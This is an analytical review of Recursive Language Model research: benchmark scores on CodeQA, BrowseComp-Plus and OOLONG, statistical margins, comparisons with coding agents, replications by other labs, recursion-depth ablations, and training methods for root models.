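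BrowseComp-Plus has 150 tasks, and the margin of error on the RLM's score is about 4.5 points. OpenCode answered 141 questions correctly and the RLM answered 137, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The RLM's 21-point lead over compaction is far too large to be due to chance.

OOLONG is the most uncertain of the headline results. The RLM leads GPT-5 alone by 12 points, but the margin of error on that difference would be about 19 points if each method had done a separate set of 50 tasks. That somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both methods did the same tasks, so neither could have had an easier set. The comparison depends on the tasks that only one method solved. If every answer is treated as right or wrong, a 12-point lead is six tasks. If the RLM solved everything GPT-5 did and six more, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance would be about 3%. If it solved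 11 tasks that GPT-5 missed and missed 5 that GPT-5 solved, the probability would be about 21%. The researchers report that the RLM generally solved the same tasks as the other methods and others as well, especially with GPT-5, which favours the first case.

OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 tasks, but the 53-point lead there is so large that the small sample hardly matters. Even if every answer earned either full marks or zero, which would make the scores vary as much as possible, the lead would be more than four standard errors.

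These calculations account only for chance in which tasks were sampled. An RLM can also take a different path on each attempt at the same task, and one run per task isn't enough to distinguish this variation from a difference in ability.

### Problems with the comparisons

The Claude Code comparison changes both the model and the scaffold. With the input in a file, Claude Code scored 62.0 on CodeQA, 84.0 on BrowseComp-Plus and 48.0 on OOLONG, all equal to or below the RLM's scores. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from using Claude Opus 4.1 instead of GPT-5, but *Recursive Agent Harnesses* suggests it could be a lot. When its agent switched from GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with nothing else changed, its score on another set of OOLONG tasks rose from 81.4 to 89.8. That 8.4-point gain is nearly as large as the 9.6-point difference between the agent and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,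 when both used GPT-5. OpenCode is therefore the better comparison for the RLM.

The compaction agent used GPT-5-nano, a weaker model than GPT-5, to write its summaries. The researchers tested both models as summarizers on 20 random BrowseComp-Plus questions and found comparable results. But 20 questions could reveal only a large difference, and the check didn't cover CodeQA, where inputs are also long enough to need summaries.

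On OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, the choice of model probably made no difference, because the inputs fit easily in GPT-5's window and the agent did not need to summarise them. The agent's scores and costs are almost the same as GPT-5's alone, so those two columns provide very little evidence about compaction.

On CodeQA, some inputs were too long for GPT-5, which scored 24.0, just below what guessing would give. The RLM scored 38 points higher than GPT-5 alone, partly because GPT-5 could not process those inputs. It scored only four points higher than compaction, which could process every input.

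OOLONG-Pairs is the smallest benchmark and the one on which the RLM does best, and the researchers wrote it themselves. It requires labeling every line, writing a program to combine the labels, and giving an answer that may be longer than the input. The RLM was built for this combination. That doesn't make the result wrong, and some real work has the same form, such as listing every pair of duplicate customer records. But the lead is unlikely to be close to 53 points on tasks that need only a short answer. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab describe tests on harder and more natural long-input tasks as underexplored.

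### From 8,000 to 1 million tokens

The researchers compared GPT-5 alone with the RLM at depth 1 on S-NIAH, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs. To separate the effect of input length from that of the task, they ran each test at lengths that doubled from 8,192 to 1,048,576 tokens.

GPT-5 alone handled S-NIAH well even in long texts. On OOLONG, its score fell as the list grew. On OOLONG-Pairs, its score fell much sooner and was close to zero at 32,000 tokens, less than an eighth of GPT-5's window. The RLM's scores fell too, but more slowly. The curves support the researchers' expectation that how much of its window a model can use depends on the task, although OOLONG-Pairs scores reflect the difficulty of writing a long answer as well as reading the input.

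At the two shortest lengths, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, GPT-5 alone did at least as well as the RLM. The first version of "Recursive Language Models" says that the base model outperforms the RLM on small inputs, although an RLM can in principle do anything the plain model can, since the root could pass the whole text to one model call. In practice, the root has to write code, interpret the output and return the answer correctly, and it can make mistakes at each step that a direct answer avoids.

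The May revision drops the statement about small inputs and says only that the RLM consistently outperforms GPT-5 beyond 16,384 tokens, or about 25 A4 pages. On S-NIAH, the advantage can only be small until the text exceeds GPT-5's window, because GPT-5 alone scores almost perfectly up to that point. The two longest inputs, about 524,000 and 1,049,000 tokens, exceed the window, so the RLM outperforms GPT-5 there simply because GPT-5 can't take in the whole text. The fairest evidence on context rot therefore comes from the lengths between 16,384 and 524,000 tokens.

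A separate test used 20 of the 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions and varied the number of documents. GPT-5 got worse as the number grew, even when a search had selected documents for it in advance. Only the RLM and an agent that could search repeatedly did reasonably well with 100 documents or more. With 1,000 documents, the RLM answered all 20 questions correctly. The researchers called this "perfect performance", but that partly reflects the small sample. The RLM answered 137 of the full 150 questions correctly, so a random 20 of those questions would give a perfect score about one time in seven.

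### How far beyond the window

The abstracts of the December 2025 and January 2026 versions claimed that RLMs handle inputs "up to two orders of magnitude beyond model context windows". GPT-5's window is 272,000 tokens, so 100 times that would be about 27 million. The largest inputs tested were 11 million tokens, about 40 times the window. The May abstract corrects the claim to more than one order of magnitude.

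The original claim does hold for Qwen3-8B, since the largest inputs were more than 300 times longer than its window of about 32,000 tokens. But although the model could accept inputs of that size as an RLM, it could rarely use them before any special training, and answered only three of the 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions (2%) correctly.

The same inputs are only about 11 times as long as the million-token windows of late-2026 models. Testing those models at 40 times their window would require inputs of 40 million tokens.

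The revisions also made the comparisons harder for the RLM. The first version included no coding agents for comparison and tested lengths only up to 262,144 tokens. The January version added CodeAct with sub-calls, and the May version added OpenCode and Claude Code and extended the tested lengths to a million tokens. The RLM's scores barely changed. On OOLONG, its score with GPT-5 fell from 56.5 to 56.0, although the text of the May version still reports a 28.4% gain, which matches the older score.

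Zhang and Khattab reported a larger gain in the October 2025 blog post, where GPT-5-mini as an RLM gave more than twice as many correct answers on OOLONG as GPT-5 alone. In the paper, an RLM with the stronger GPT-5 as its root scores a little over a quarter higher than GPT-5 alone, so the earlier result is best treated as out of date.

### Tests by other researchers

The closest independent check comes from Apple. In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, its researchers reran the RLM with the same models on three of the benchmarks:

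| RLM, depth 1 | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MIT | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5, Apple | 59.5 | 86.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, MIT | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, Apple | 59.8 | 37.1 | 45.7 |

Five of Apple's six scores are lower than MIT's, but only the two on BrowseComp-Plus differ by more than four points. Apple used GPT-5-mini to judge whether answers were correct, which could explain some of the difference. The MIT scores for the RLM seem broadly repeatable. However, the rerun doesn't confirm the RLM's lead on these benchmarks, because Apple copied the competing methods' scores from the MIT paper.

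Apple ran the plain models itself in a larger test of input length, using about 650 OOLONG tasks of 1,000 to 4 million tokens and the roughly 500 tasks in LongBench-v2. Below 131,000 tokens, the RLM often did worse than the plain model. This seems to conflict with MIT's finding that the RLM does better beyond 16,384 tokens. Averaging may explain part of the difference, because Apple's under-131,000 group includes inputs of only a few thousand tokens, where the MIT researchers also found that the plain model did better. Still, the MIT results aren't enough to conclude that an RLM will help with a 50,000-token document.

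The full LongBench-v2 also covers subjects that CodeQA doesn't. Apple found the RLM more useful for code and structured data than for questions about documents or past conversations. Apple's researchers argue that the MIT benchmarks mostly test search, where an RLM has an advantage because it can use code to navigate a well-organised input. That description fits CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus but not OOLONG, in which a model has to classify nearly every line.

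*Recursive Agent Harnesses* relays a third set of scores, from a group led by Cao. On 199 OOLONG tasks with inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens, GPT-5 scored 59.2 with the full text in its context window, 64.4 as an RLM and 71.8 in Codex. Codex's lead over the RLM is about seven points, which is within the margin of error of roughly nine. Together with the OpenCode results, these scores suggest that a good coding agent does nearly as well as an RLM, or better, on many long inputs.

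*Recursive Agent Harnesses* reports a score of 81.4 for its own agent with GPT-5, with a 95% interval of 76.0 to 86.5. It also reports a 17-point lead over the RLM, with an interval of 11.5 to 22.0, but that interval treats the RLM's score as exact, which makes the lead look more certain than it is. The paper describes the RLM in this test as unable to run code. Either the tested system lacked the central feature of an RLM, or the description is wrong and the paper's explanation for the gap needs to be re-examined.

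The agent's scores still fell with length. With GPT-5, it scored above 90 at most lengths up to 64,000 tokens, but 53.3 at a million and 66.7 at 4 million. Each length had only 14 to 16 tasks, and the interval for the score at a million tokens runs from 26.7 to 80.0, so the exact shape of the curve is unreliable.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* found opposite effects for two other models. On 20 OOLONG tasks of up to about 65,000 tokens, DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0.0 alone to 42.1 as an RLM, while Kimi K2 fell from 86.6 to 60.0. DeepSeek's rise provides almost no evidence about context rot because, according to the paper's appendix, the plain model had found the answers but lost every point for writing long explanations instead of using the required format. The paper nevertheless presents the rise as a successful replication.

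Formatting affected the RLM runs as well. All of Kimi's RLM runs failed until the author changed the code, because the software couldn't separate the model's reasoning from its answers. In one later run, Kimi worked for 20 minutes and then returned a line of Python that would have printed the answer, instead of the answer itself. So some of Kimi's 27-point drop may have come from the software around the model.

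Both plain models solved the easy needle task perfectly. As RLMs, DeepSeek was right 17 times out of 20 and Kimi 18. These drops are small, but they are consistent with the other evidence that an RLM can only do worse on a task the model already handles.

### Results with newer models

The main MIT results come from models released in 2025, and current models may have less context rot. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran new tests on OOLONG at 256,000 tokens and OOLONG-Pairs at 32,000. They included GPT-6 Astra running as an RLM, but only as a reference for much smaller models they had trained. The comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra without the RLM, so it can't show whether such a strong model still benefits from one.

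*LCM* (2026) compares a new agent called Volt with Claude Code on the same part of OOLONG. Both agents use Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model and can pass simple jobs, such as labelling single items, to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, so any difference between them should come from the scaffold. This avoids one of the problems with the MIT comparisons. Adding an RLM that uses the same two models would show whether the 2025 results carry over to a stronger model.

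## Which part of the design accounts for the gains

OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did about as well as the RLM on three of the four main benchmarks when it had the input in a file. Recursion therefore can't explain all of the RLM's gains.

The design has three ingredients. The input stays outside the context window, the root model writes code to handle it, and that code can call other models. Older methods have some of these but seldom all three:

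| Method | Input stays outside the window | Model writes code to handle it | Code can call models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Yes | No | No |
| Compaction | No | No | No |
| CodeAct | No | Yes | In one version |
| Ordinary sub-agents | Depends on the agent | Depends on the agent | No |
| Coding agent with a file | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| RLM, depth 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| RLM, depth 1 or more | Yes | Yes | Yes |

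Retrieval keeps the collection outside the model's context window, but a search engine picks the passages by a fixed rule. In ordinary sub-agent systems, code can't call the sub-agents, so the main agent has to write out each request.

### The dispute over what is new

In a Hacker News thread about the paper in January 2026, one reader asked, "Isn't this just subagents?" and thought the idea was neat but not new. Another wondered how anyone could call a system with a depth of 1 recursive. A third compared it to retrieval, except that the model, rather than a human programmer, writes the search procedure.

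*RLM*, a review on Luna Shi's website, argues that the paper's main contribution is keeping the prompt in an external variable, and that recursion is only one of the things a program can then do with it. The reviewer's evidence is that an RLM without sub-calls still handles inputs far larger than the context window. The reviewer proposes calling the method "external-memory language-model reasoning" instead.

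Zhang replies that the key feature is that "the sub-agent is called from and communicates inside of the REPL", as quoted in Elvis Saravia's explainer *Recursive Language Models* (2026). In other words, he is defending symbolic recursion. The October 2025 blog post adds that most agents split up a task, whereas an RLM can split up the context, and the model decides how. A commenter in the Hacker News thread objected that saving context is one of the few reasons competent people use sub-agents.

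In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Zhang (2026) concedes that the paper's main proposal is a scaffold. He still calls it a language model because, in the older sense, the term means any probabilistic function from text to text. This defends the name but doesn't show that recursion improves the answers.

### Moving the input into a file

The coding agents provide the cleanest test of external storage. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested each agent with the input in the prompt and again with the input in a file, using the same model both times. The arrows show how the scores changed:

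| Agent and model | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 18.0 → 64.0 | 0.0 → 94.0 | 32.0 → 52.0 | 3.1 → 4.8 |
| OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder | 12.0 → 40.0 | 0.0 → 58.0 | 36.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 2.1 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.1 | 12.0 → 62.0 | 0.0 → 84.0 | 40.2 → 48.0 | 0.1 → 6.5 |

The largest gains are on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, where some or all of the inputs are too long for the context window. The OOLONG inputs fit, so those results are better evidence of whether storing the input in the Python environment helps with context rot. GPT-5 gained 20 points on OOLONG and Claude Opus 4.1 gained about 8, but Qwen3-Coder lost 12. A model that makes many coding mistakes may do better if it reads the input directly.

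On OOLONG-Pairs, the file made little difference. Yet with GPT-5, an RLM without sub-calls scored 43.9 on that benchmark while OpenCode scored 4.8, although both had the list outside the context window and could write code. Sub-calls therefore can't explain the gap.

A fourth ingredient, the ability to return a variable as the answer, may explain the 39-point gap. An RLM can do this, while a coding agent normally has to write out thousands of pairs. The researchers' comparison doesn't include an RLM that has to write out its answers, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from this ability and how much from other differences, such as the prompts.

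### Adding sub-calls

These are the RLM's scores at each maximum depth:

| Model and benchmark | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
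| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

With GPT-5, the RLM achieves most of its gain on three of the benchmarks without sub-calls (depth 0). On CodeQA, the score rises from 24.0 for GPT-5 alone to 58.0 without sub-calls and 62.0 with them. On BrowseComp-Plus, it rises from 0 to 88.0 without sub-calls and 91.3 with them. On OOLONG-Pairs, about three-quarters of the gain comes without sub-calls. On OOLONG, however, the RLM without sub-calls scores 8 points below GPT-5 alone, and adding sub-calls raises its score by 20 points.

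That 20-point gain would strongly support Zhang's reply if it were reliable. But *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, a paper from Apple, made the same comparison and found that sub-calls added only 2.5 points. Apple's RLM without sub-calls scored 50.5 on OOLONG, close to OpenCode's 52.0 with a file, so MIT's 36.0 looks unusually low. With only 50 tasks, the low score could be due to chance.

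The next table shows how many points sub-calls added or removed in each lab's tests:

| Model and lab | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MIT | +4.0 | +3.3 | +20.0 |
| GPT-5, Apple | −5.7 | −3.7 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, MIT | −10.0 | −1.3 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, Apple | +6.0 | +0.8 | +6.6 |

For both models, the two labs disagree about whether sub-calls help on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. On OOLONG, where nearly every line has to be judged, sub-calls helped in all four comparisons. A gain of about 5 points seems more realistic than 20.

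Sub-calls also seem to help little unless the input is stored outside the model's context window. CodeAct keeps the input in the window, and its version with sub-calls scored only 2 points higher on OOLONG and 4 higher on OOLONG-Pairs than its version without them when both used GPT-5. With Qwen3-Coder, the version with sub-calls scored lower on both benchmarks. The comparison isn't perfect, because only the version without sub-calls had a search tool.

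The coding agent in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* also launches its sub-agents from code, which may explain its lead over Codex. According to the paper, commercial coding agents have begun to do this too, most recently in Anthropic's "dynamic workflows". Zhang therefore seems right that launching calls from code is useful, but this feature no longer clearly separates an RLM from a coding agent.

The model may not even need to write the loop. In *LCM*, the software provides an operation called LLM-Map, which sends a request about each item in a list to a model in parallel. The paper compares this to programmers replacing GOTO, a command that can jump to any line, with structured loops. The model has less freedom, but the process is certain to finish. The paper's agent, Volt, beat Claude Code on OOLONG at every length from 32,000 to a million tokens. Its memory system, which links each summary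 to the original messages, may account for some of that lead.

### Going deeper than one level

With GPT-5, going from depth 1 to depth 3 makes little difference except on OOLONG-Pairs. The 2-point gain on OOLONG equals one task in 50, and the gain on BrowseComp-Plus is one question in 150. On CodeQA, the RLM solves two more tasks at depth 2, then four fewer at depth 3.

The OOLONG-Pairs score rises with each added level of recursion, from 58.0 at depth 1 to 76.0 at depth 3. This rise might still be luck, because there are only 20 queries and each score could have a standard error of up to 11 points. But a real gain is plausible, because a small improvement in labelling users can produce a larger one in pairs. If a pair is correct only when both users are labelled correctly, labelling about 87% of users correctly instead of 76% would raise the share of correct pairs from 58% to 76%.

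Qwen3-Coder often does worse with deeper recursion. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute this to syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, that spread into the sub-calls. At depth 1, only the root writes code, and it can fix an error on its next turn. At depth 2, nested RLMs also write code, and one that fails may return a useless reply to the program that called it. If each nested run had a 5% chance of failing and the answer depended on ten of them, all ten would succeed about 60% of the time.

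The researchers support this explanation by counting the depth-1 runs with at least one syntax error. Qwen3-Coder had far more such runs than GPT-5, even among those that reached the right answer. But the count doesn't include the nested runs, where the extra damage would occur, and the correct runs show that a root model can often recover from an error.

Syntax errors also don't explain the result on BrowseComp-Plus, where Qwen3-Coder's score rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.0 at depth 2. That is 35 more correct answers out of 150, far too many to be due to chance. Ten documents from this benchmark can easily total 80,000 tokens, and a nested RLM can search them instead of reading them in full. Extra depth may therefore help when the pieces are still long, but mostly add opportunities for mistakes when they are short lists of questions.

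Qwen3-Coder's average score across the four benchmarks drops by only about 1.5 points from depth 1 to depth 3. It is highest at depth 0, by a fraction of a point.

The independent study *Think, But Don't Overthink* also found lower scores at depth 2. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 42.1 at depth 1 to 33.7, and Kimi K2 fell from 60.0 to 55.0. On the easy needle task, DeepSeek fell from 85% to 70%, a difference of only three questions, while Kimi stayed at 90%. The author recommends a better way to make the model stop.

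*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for greater depth. It proves that if each context can hold *S* tokens, models that call one another recursively can solve any problem that takes up to exp(O(*S*)) steps. A standard model with a single context would need that context to be exponentially long. With a depth of 1, the limit is about *S*² steps, according to the Stanford slides. The main context has room for roughly *S* calls, each with room for roughly *S* steps.

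This limit matters less for an RLM, because the number of calls its code can make doesn't depend on the space in the root's window.

### Eight attempts and a vote

Apple's researchers developed self-reflective program search (SRLM) to test whether recursion was necessary. SRLM makes eight separate attempts at each question, with or without sub-calls, and then chooses one.

SRLM first finds the most common answer and discards every run that gave a different one. It then compares the remaining runs by their length and the model's stated confidence. The model rates its confidence at each step on a scale up to 100. If *ν*ₜ is the rating at step *t* and *L* is the number of tokens the model wrote, the run's score is

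*s* = *L* × Σ log(*ν*ₜ/100)

The score is zero if the model is fully confident at every step and negative otherwise, so SRLM picks the run closest to zero. For example, a run with four steps at 90% confidence and 5,000 tokens scores about −2,100, while a run with six steps at 80% confidence and 9,000 tokens scores about −12,000. SRLM would pick the first run, which is shorter and more confident.

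As defined in the paper, this last comparison should rarely affect the answer, because all the remaining runs already agree. It could matter if the vote is tied or if the software counts differently worded answers as the same. Yet the researchers report that combining the vote, confidence and length works better than using any one alone, so their program may do something that isn't in the formulas.

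These are Apple's results:

| Model and method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run with sub-calls | 59.5 | 86.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5, eight runs without sub-calls | 74.1 | 94.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5, eight runs with sub-calls | 68.9 | 92.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, one run with sub-calls | 59.8 | 37.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, eight runs without sub-calls | 59.0 | 50.1 | 45.9 |
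| Qwen3-Coder, eight runs with sub-calls | 64.9 | 59.7 | 51.8 |

On every benchmark, eight runs without sub-calls did about as well as one run with them, or better. The researchers conclude that recursion is not the main source of the RLM's performance. They compare the methods by time, which favours SRLM because its eight runs happen in parallel, but the user still pays for all eight. The "up to 22%" improvement in the abstract is a gain of 22.6 percentage points by Qwen3-Coder on BrowseComp-Plus, using a version of SRLM with sub-calls.

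A fairer test of recursion compares eight runs with sub-calls to eight without. For Qwen3-Coder, sub-calls raised all three scores by 6 to 10 points. For GPT-5, they added about 5 points on OOLONG but lowered the other two scores. The researchers suggest that sub-calls may disrupt a model that is already good with long inputs. Another possibility is that GPT-5 loses accuracy by giving work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Running the sub-calls on GPT-5 itself would help show which explanation is right.

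Apple's conclusion is convincing for GPT-5 on code bases and document searches. It is weaker for tasks that need a judgement on every line, since both models got their best OOLONG scores with sub-calls. Apple's researchers did not test OOLONG-Pairs.

### Letting the model edit its history

An RLM keeps the input out of its context window, but the history of its own work still grows with every turn. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) let the model shorten that history itself. Their software copies the contents of the window into a file, which the model can edit with ordinary shell commands, and the next turn starts from the edited version. For example, after twenty searches that found nothing, the model could replace the results with a one-line note. In one run with several helper agents, the model kept a status board, edited it 163 times and kept its context within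 about 8,000 tokens.

Editing can make a turn require more computation, because prompt caching normally reuses a server's saved calculations only up to the first change in the text. In the researchers' example of a 20,000-token prompt, a turn after an edit at the beginning takes 7.7 times as much computation as a turn that only adds text.

The researchers compared this method with an RLM and several others on BrowseComp-Plus, using Qwen3.6-27B with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Their method scored 59.4%. The next best, Codex-style compaction, used more computation and scored about 53%, and the RLM scored no higher than that.

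This result is weak evidence about the value of keeping the input outside the window, because the agents searched for documents with a tool instead of starting with the whole collection in the prompt. It mostly compares what each method did with the documents it found. The researchers' own benchmark, ContextBench, suits RLMs even less. Its input arrives as messages in the conversation, so it enters the window before the model can store it elsewhere, and answers saved only in files don't count.

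Shao and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary. A combined system could keep a large input in a variable, as an RLM does, and let the root delete old code and output from its history.

NVIDIA's *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) also found large gains when the model, instead of the software, decided when and what to compact. With a 32,000-token budget, GPT 6.1's score on OfficeQA Pro v2, a test of document research, rose from 21% to 56%. The gains were largest when the token budget was small, and models differed widely in how they used this control. An RLM with a large window and a cap of 30 turns would probably benefit less, since its history rarely fills the window.

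### Reading without code

*Periscope* (Eltahir, Obayd and colleagues, 2026) uses no model-written code. Its software divides a text into 500-token chunks and arranges them in a square grid. A 450,000-token text, for example, gives 900 chunks in 30 rows and 30 columns. Each row is a continuous passage, while each column contains every thirtieth chunk and so samples the whole text. The model reads every row and column separately, in 60 calls of 15,000 tokens each.

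Each call asks the same multiple-choice question and includes an option for passages with no evidence. The software reads the probability of each option directly from the model rather than having it write a reply. For each answer, it then combines the highest row and column scores. If one row and one column both strongly support option B, the chunk where they cross probably contains the evidence. The software can answer from these scores or send the 30 highest-scoring chunks to the model in a final call.

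With a window of *W* tokens and chunks of *c* tokens, the method can cover about *W*²/*c* tokens. A 32,000-token window is therefore enough for a text of about 2 million tokens.

On the 503 questions of LongBench v2, Qwen3.5-27B scored 52.7 with Periscope and 55.9 when it read as much of each text as fitted in a 262,000-token window. On the 33 questions with texts of more than a million tokens, it did better with Periscope, 60.6 to 51.5, but that is a difference of only three questions. On a benchmark of whole novels, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 82.1 with Periscope and at most 77.3 when it read the text directly.

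The clearer advantage is lower memory use. The larger model could handle a 4.5-million-token text on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, while reading the text in one pass would require 296 gigabytes for the saved calculations alone.

The Periscope results show that a model can answer multiple-choice questions about texts far longer than its context window without writing code or making recursive calls, though the researchers did not compare Periscope with an RLM. The method did worse than direct reading when the evidence was spread over several documents. It also needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it can't write out a list of pairs. Counting the delivery complaints would be difficult even with four totals to choose from, because Periscope searches for the passages that best support each answer, and no single passage contains the total.

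## Training models to work as RLMs

In the main MIT tests, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder worked as RLMs with only a system prompt and no special training. Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026), in *The Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis*, argue that leading models are already good enough for the next big advance, and that poor use of individual model calls holds them back. They expect the advance to come from models that split up tasks and manage the calls themselves, which is roughly what the root model does in an RLM.

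### Where untrained models fall short

A root model has to write working Python, and small models often can't. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab saw this with Qwen3-8B, and Lumelsky (2026), a developer, found the same in a 12-task comparison. A small model answered 63.2% of the questions correctly when Lumelsky called it directly, but 43.3% with the official RLM software, which also used 50% more tokens per question. Lumelsky's leaner version reached 53.7%. Each method had about 600 attempts, so these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

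Models that reason at length before replying can reach their output limit before they finish the code or the answer, as Qwen3-235B-A22B sometimes did on OOLONG. A higher limit would probably help without any training.

Stronger models can often work as the root model, but not reliably. *Post-Training RLM Agents for End-to-End M&A Diligence*, a report from the legal AI company Harvey, describes this problem in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Some runs went well, but in others the model stopped too early, delegated too little, or failed to turn the sub-models' findings into a good report.

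Better instructions can sometimes replace training, as the hints for GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini did. In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab use the LongCoT benchmark to argue that people underestimate how good current models are.

### The recipe for RLM-Qwen3-8B

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the much larger Qwen3-Coder in five steps:

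1. They ran Qwen3-Coder as the root on 750 English tasks from LongBenchPro, a benchmark of long-input tasks, with Qwen3-8B answering the sub-calls. This gave 2,250 trajectories, or three per task.
2. They discarded every trajectory that scored exactly zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072.
3. They turned each of the root's turns into a separate training example. The input was the full history up to that point, and the target was what Qwen3-Coder wrote next.
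4. They removed turns whose history was too long for Qwen3-8B's window, using a cutoff of about 100,000 characters.
5. They ran a program that corrected common mistakes in ending a run. Qwen3-Coder had misused `FINAL` in 16% of turns and `FINAL_VAR` in 13%.

Training then took 300 steps of 64 examples each. It used the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 processor running for 48 hours.

Without the corrections in the last step, Qwen3-8B learned the larger model's mistakes along with its methods. The researchers report much better performance after making them. The filter in step 2 is looser, since it keeps runs that earned only partial credit and the wasted turns in runs that eventually succeeded. Step 4 removes the later turns of long runs, so the small model saw few examples of how to continue when a problem had already taken many turns.

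### Before and after training

| Model and method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B as an RLM, untrained | 26.0 | 2.0 | 24.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B as an RLM, trained | 32.0 | 14.0 | 32.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder as an RLM | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |

The clearest gain is on BrowseComp-Plus, where the number of correct answers rose from 3 to 21 out of 150. The other gains are small. The six-point gain on CodeQA is only three more correct answers, and the model's score before training, 26%, was about what guessing would give. On OOLONG-Pairs, the model barely improved and remained far behind the model it had imitated.

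The abstract of the January 2026 version lists the improvement over the untrained model as "28.3% on average", but in the introduction the same figure is a median, which fits the scores. The relative gains are 23%, 600%, 33% and 21%, so the median is 28% and the mean is about 170%. Most of that mean comes from the 600% gain on BrowseComp-Plus.

According to the same abstract, the trained model approaches the quality of plain GPT-5 on three of the tasks. It actually scores higher than plain GPT-5 on CodeQA, BrowseComp-Plus and OOLONG-Pairs, but those are the three tasks where GPT-5's input and output limits lowered its scores most.

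Training also made the runs cheaper and more than three times faster, because the model made fewer mistakes. On OOLONG, the average cost fell from $0.19 to $0.04.

### Why training the root may be enough

An RLM run can include thousands of sub-calls, and training a model on all of them would be slow and expensive. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained only on the root's turns, because a sub-call is usually an ordinary request, such as labeling 50 complaints, which a model can handle without being trained on the loop. The root has to learn how to work with a text that isn't in its context window and when to make a sub-call.

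Harvey's experiments support this choice. Its tasks imitate a law firm's review before one company buys another. The input is a synthetic "data room" of up to 5,000 documents and 80 million tokens. The RLM writes a memo of its findings, and another model grades the memo against a list of criteria, 571 of them in one example.

The company paired four root models with three sub-models on 30 data rooms. Switching from the worst root to the best raised the score by about 38 percentage points on average, while changing the sub-model moved it by about 8. Yet the root handled very little of the text. As the root, Claude Opus 5 accounted for 3.8% of the tokens read and 1.1% of those written.

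The comparison may exaggerate the difference because all three sub-models came from the Qwen family. A much weaker sub-model could have hurt performance more, especially on tasks where each judgement is difficult.

### Learning from its own attempts

RLM-Qwen3-8B learned by imitating another model. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab expect that getting the most from RLMs will require larger models and more varied examples, and preferably attempts by the model being trained. Reinforcement learning uses such attempts. The model tries a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely.

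The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as an RLM at depth 1 on MRCRv2, in which a model must count similar passages in a long text and reproduce the right one. The training texts had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and two such passages. Training ran for 150 steps, with four attempts at each example. Every 50 steps, the researchers tested the model on texts 8 to 32 times as long, with 512,000 to 1 million tokens and eight such passages. They report that its skill carried over to these longer, harder texts.

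MRCRv2 is a favourable case because once the root has a program that finds the matching passages and picks out the right one, the same code works on a text of any length. The result is good evidence that training can teach a reusable method, but weaker evidence about texts in which every line needs a judgement, because the number of possible errors in those texts grows with their length.

Harvey applied reinforcement learning to a larger root, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, without changing the sub-models. The reward was the share of criteria the memo met. After 40 training steps, the score on 50 data rooms not used in training rose from 29.9% to 63.0%. The root made 64% more sub-calls, and the average share of a data room that reached at least one model in the run rose from 62% to 96%, although the reward did not measure coverage. The root also learned to write the memo in stages while it reviewed the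 findings, instead of trying to write the whole memo at the end as it had before training.

Some of the gain could come from learning to fit quirks in the marking model's scoring rather than to answer better, since the company used the same kind of score for training and testing. The rise in coverage suggests that much of the gain is real. The final score is close to the 62.4% average of seven models used as roots in the same scaffold without this training, so in this test, training raised a weak root to about an average level.

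Imitation also worked for GLM-5.2. After the company fine-tuned the model on its own best runs, its score on a separate set of 20 data rooms rose from 46.1% to 60.1%. The number of sub-calls also tracked the size of the data room much more closely after training, with the correlation rising from 0.17 to 0.84.

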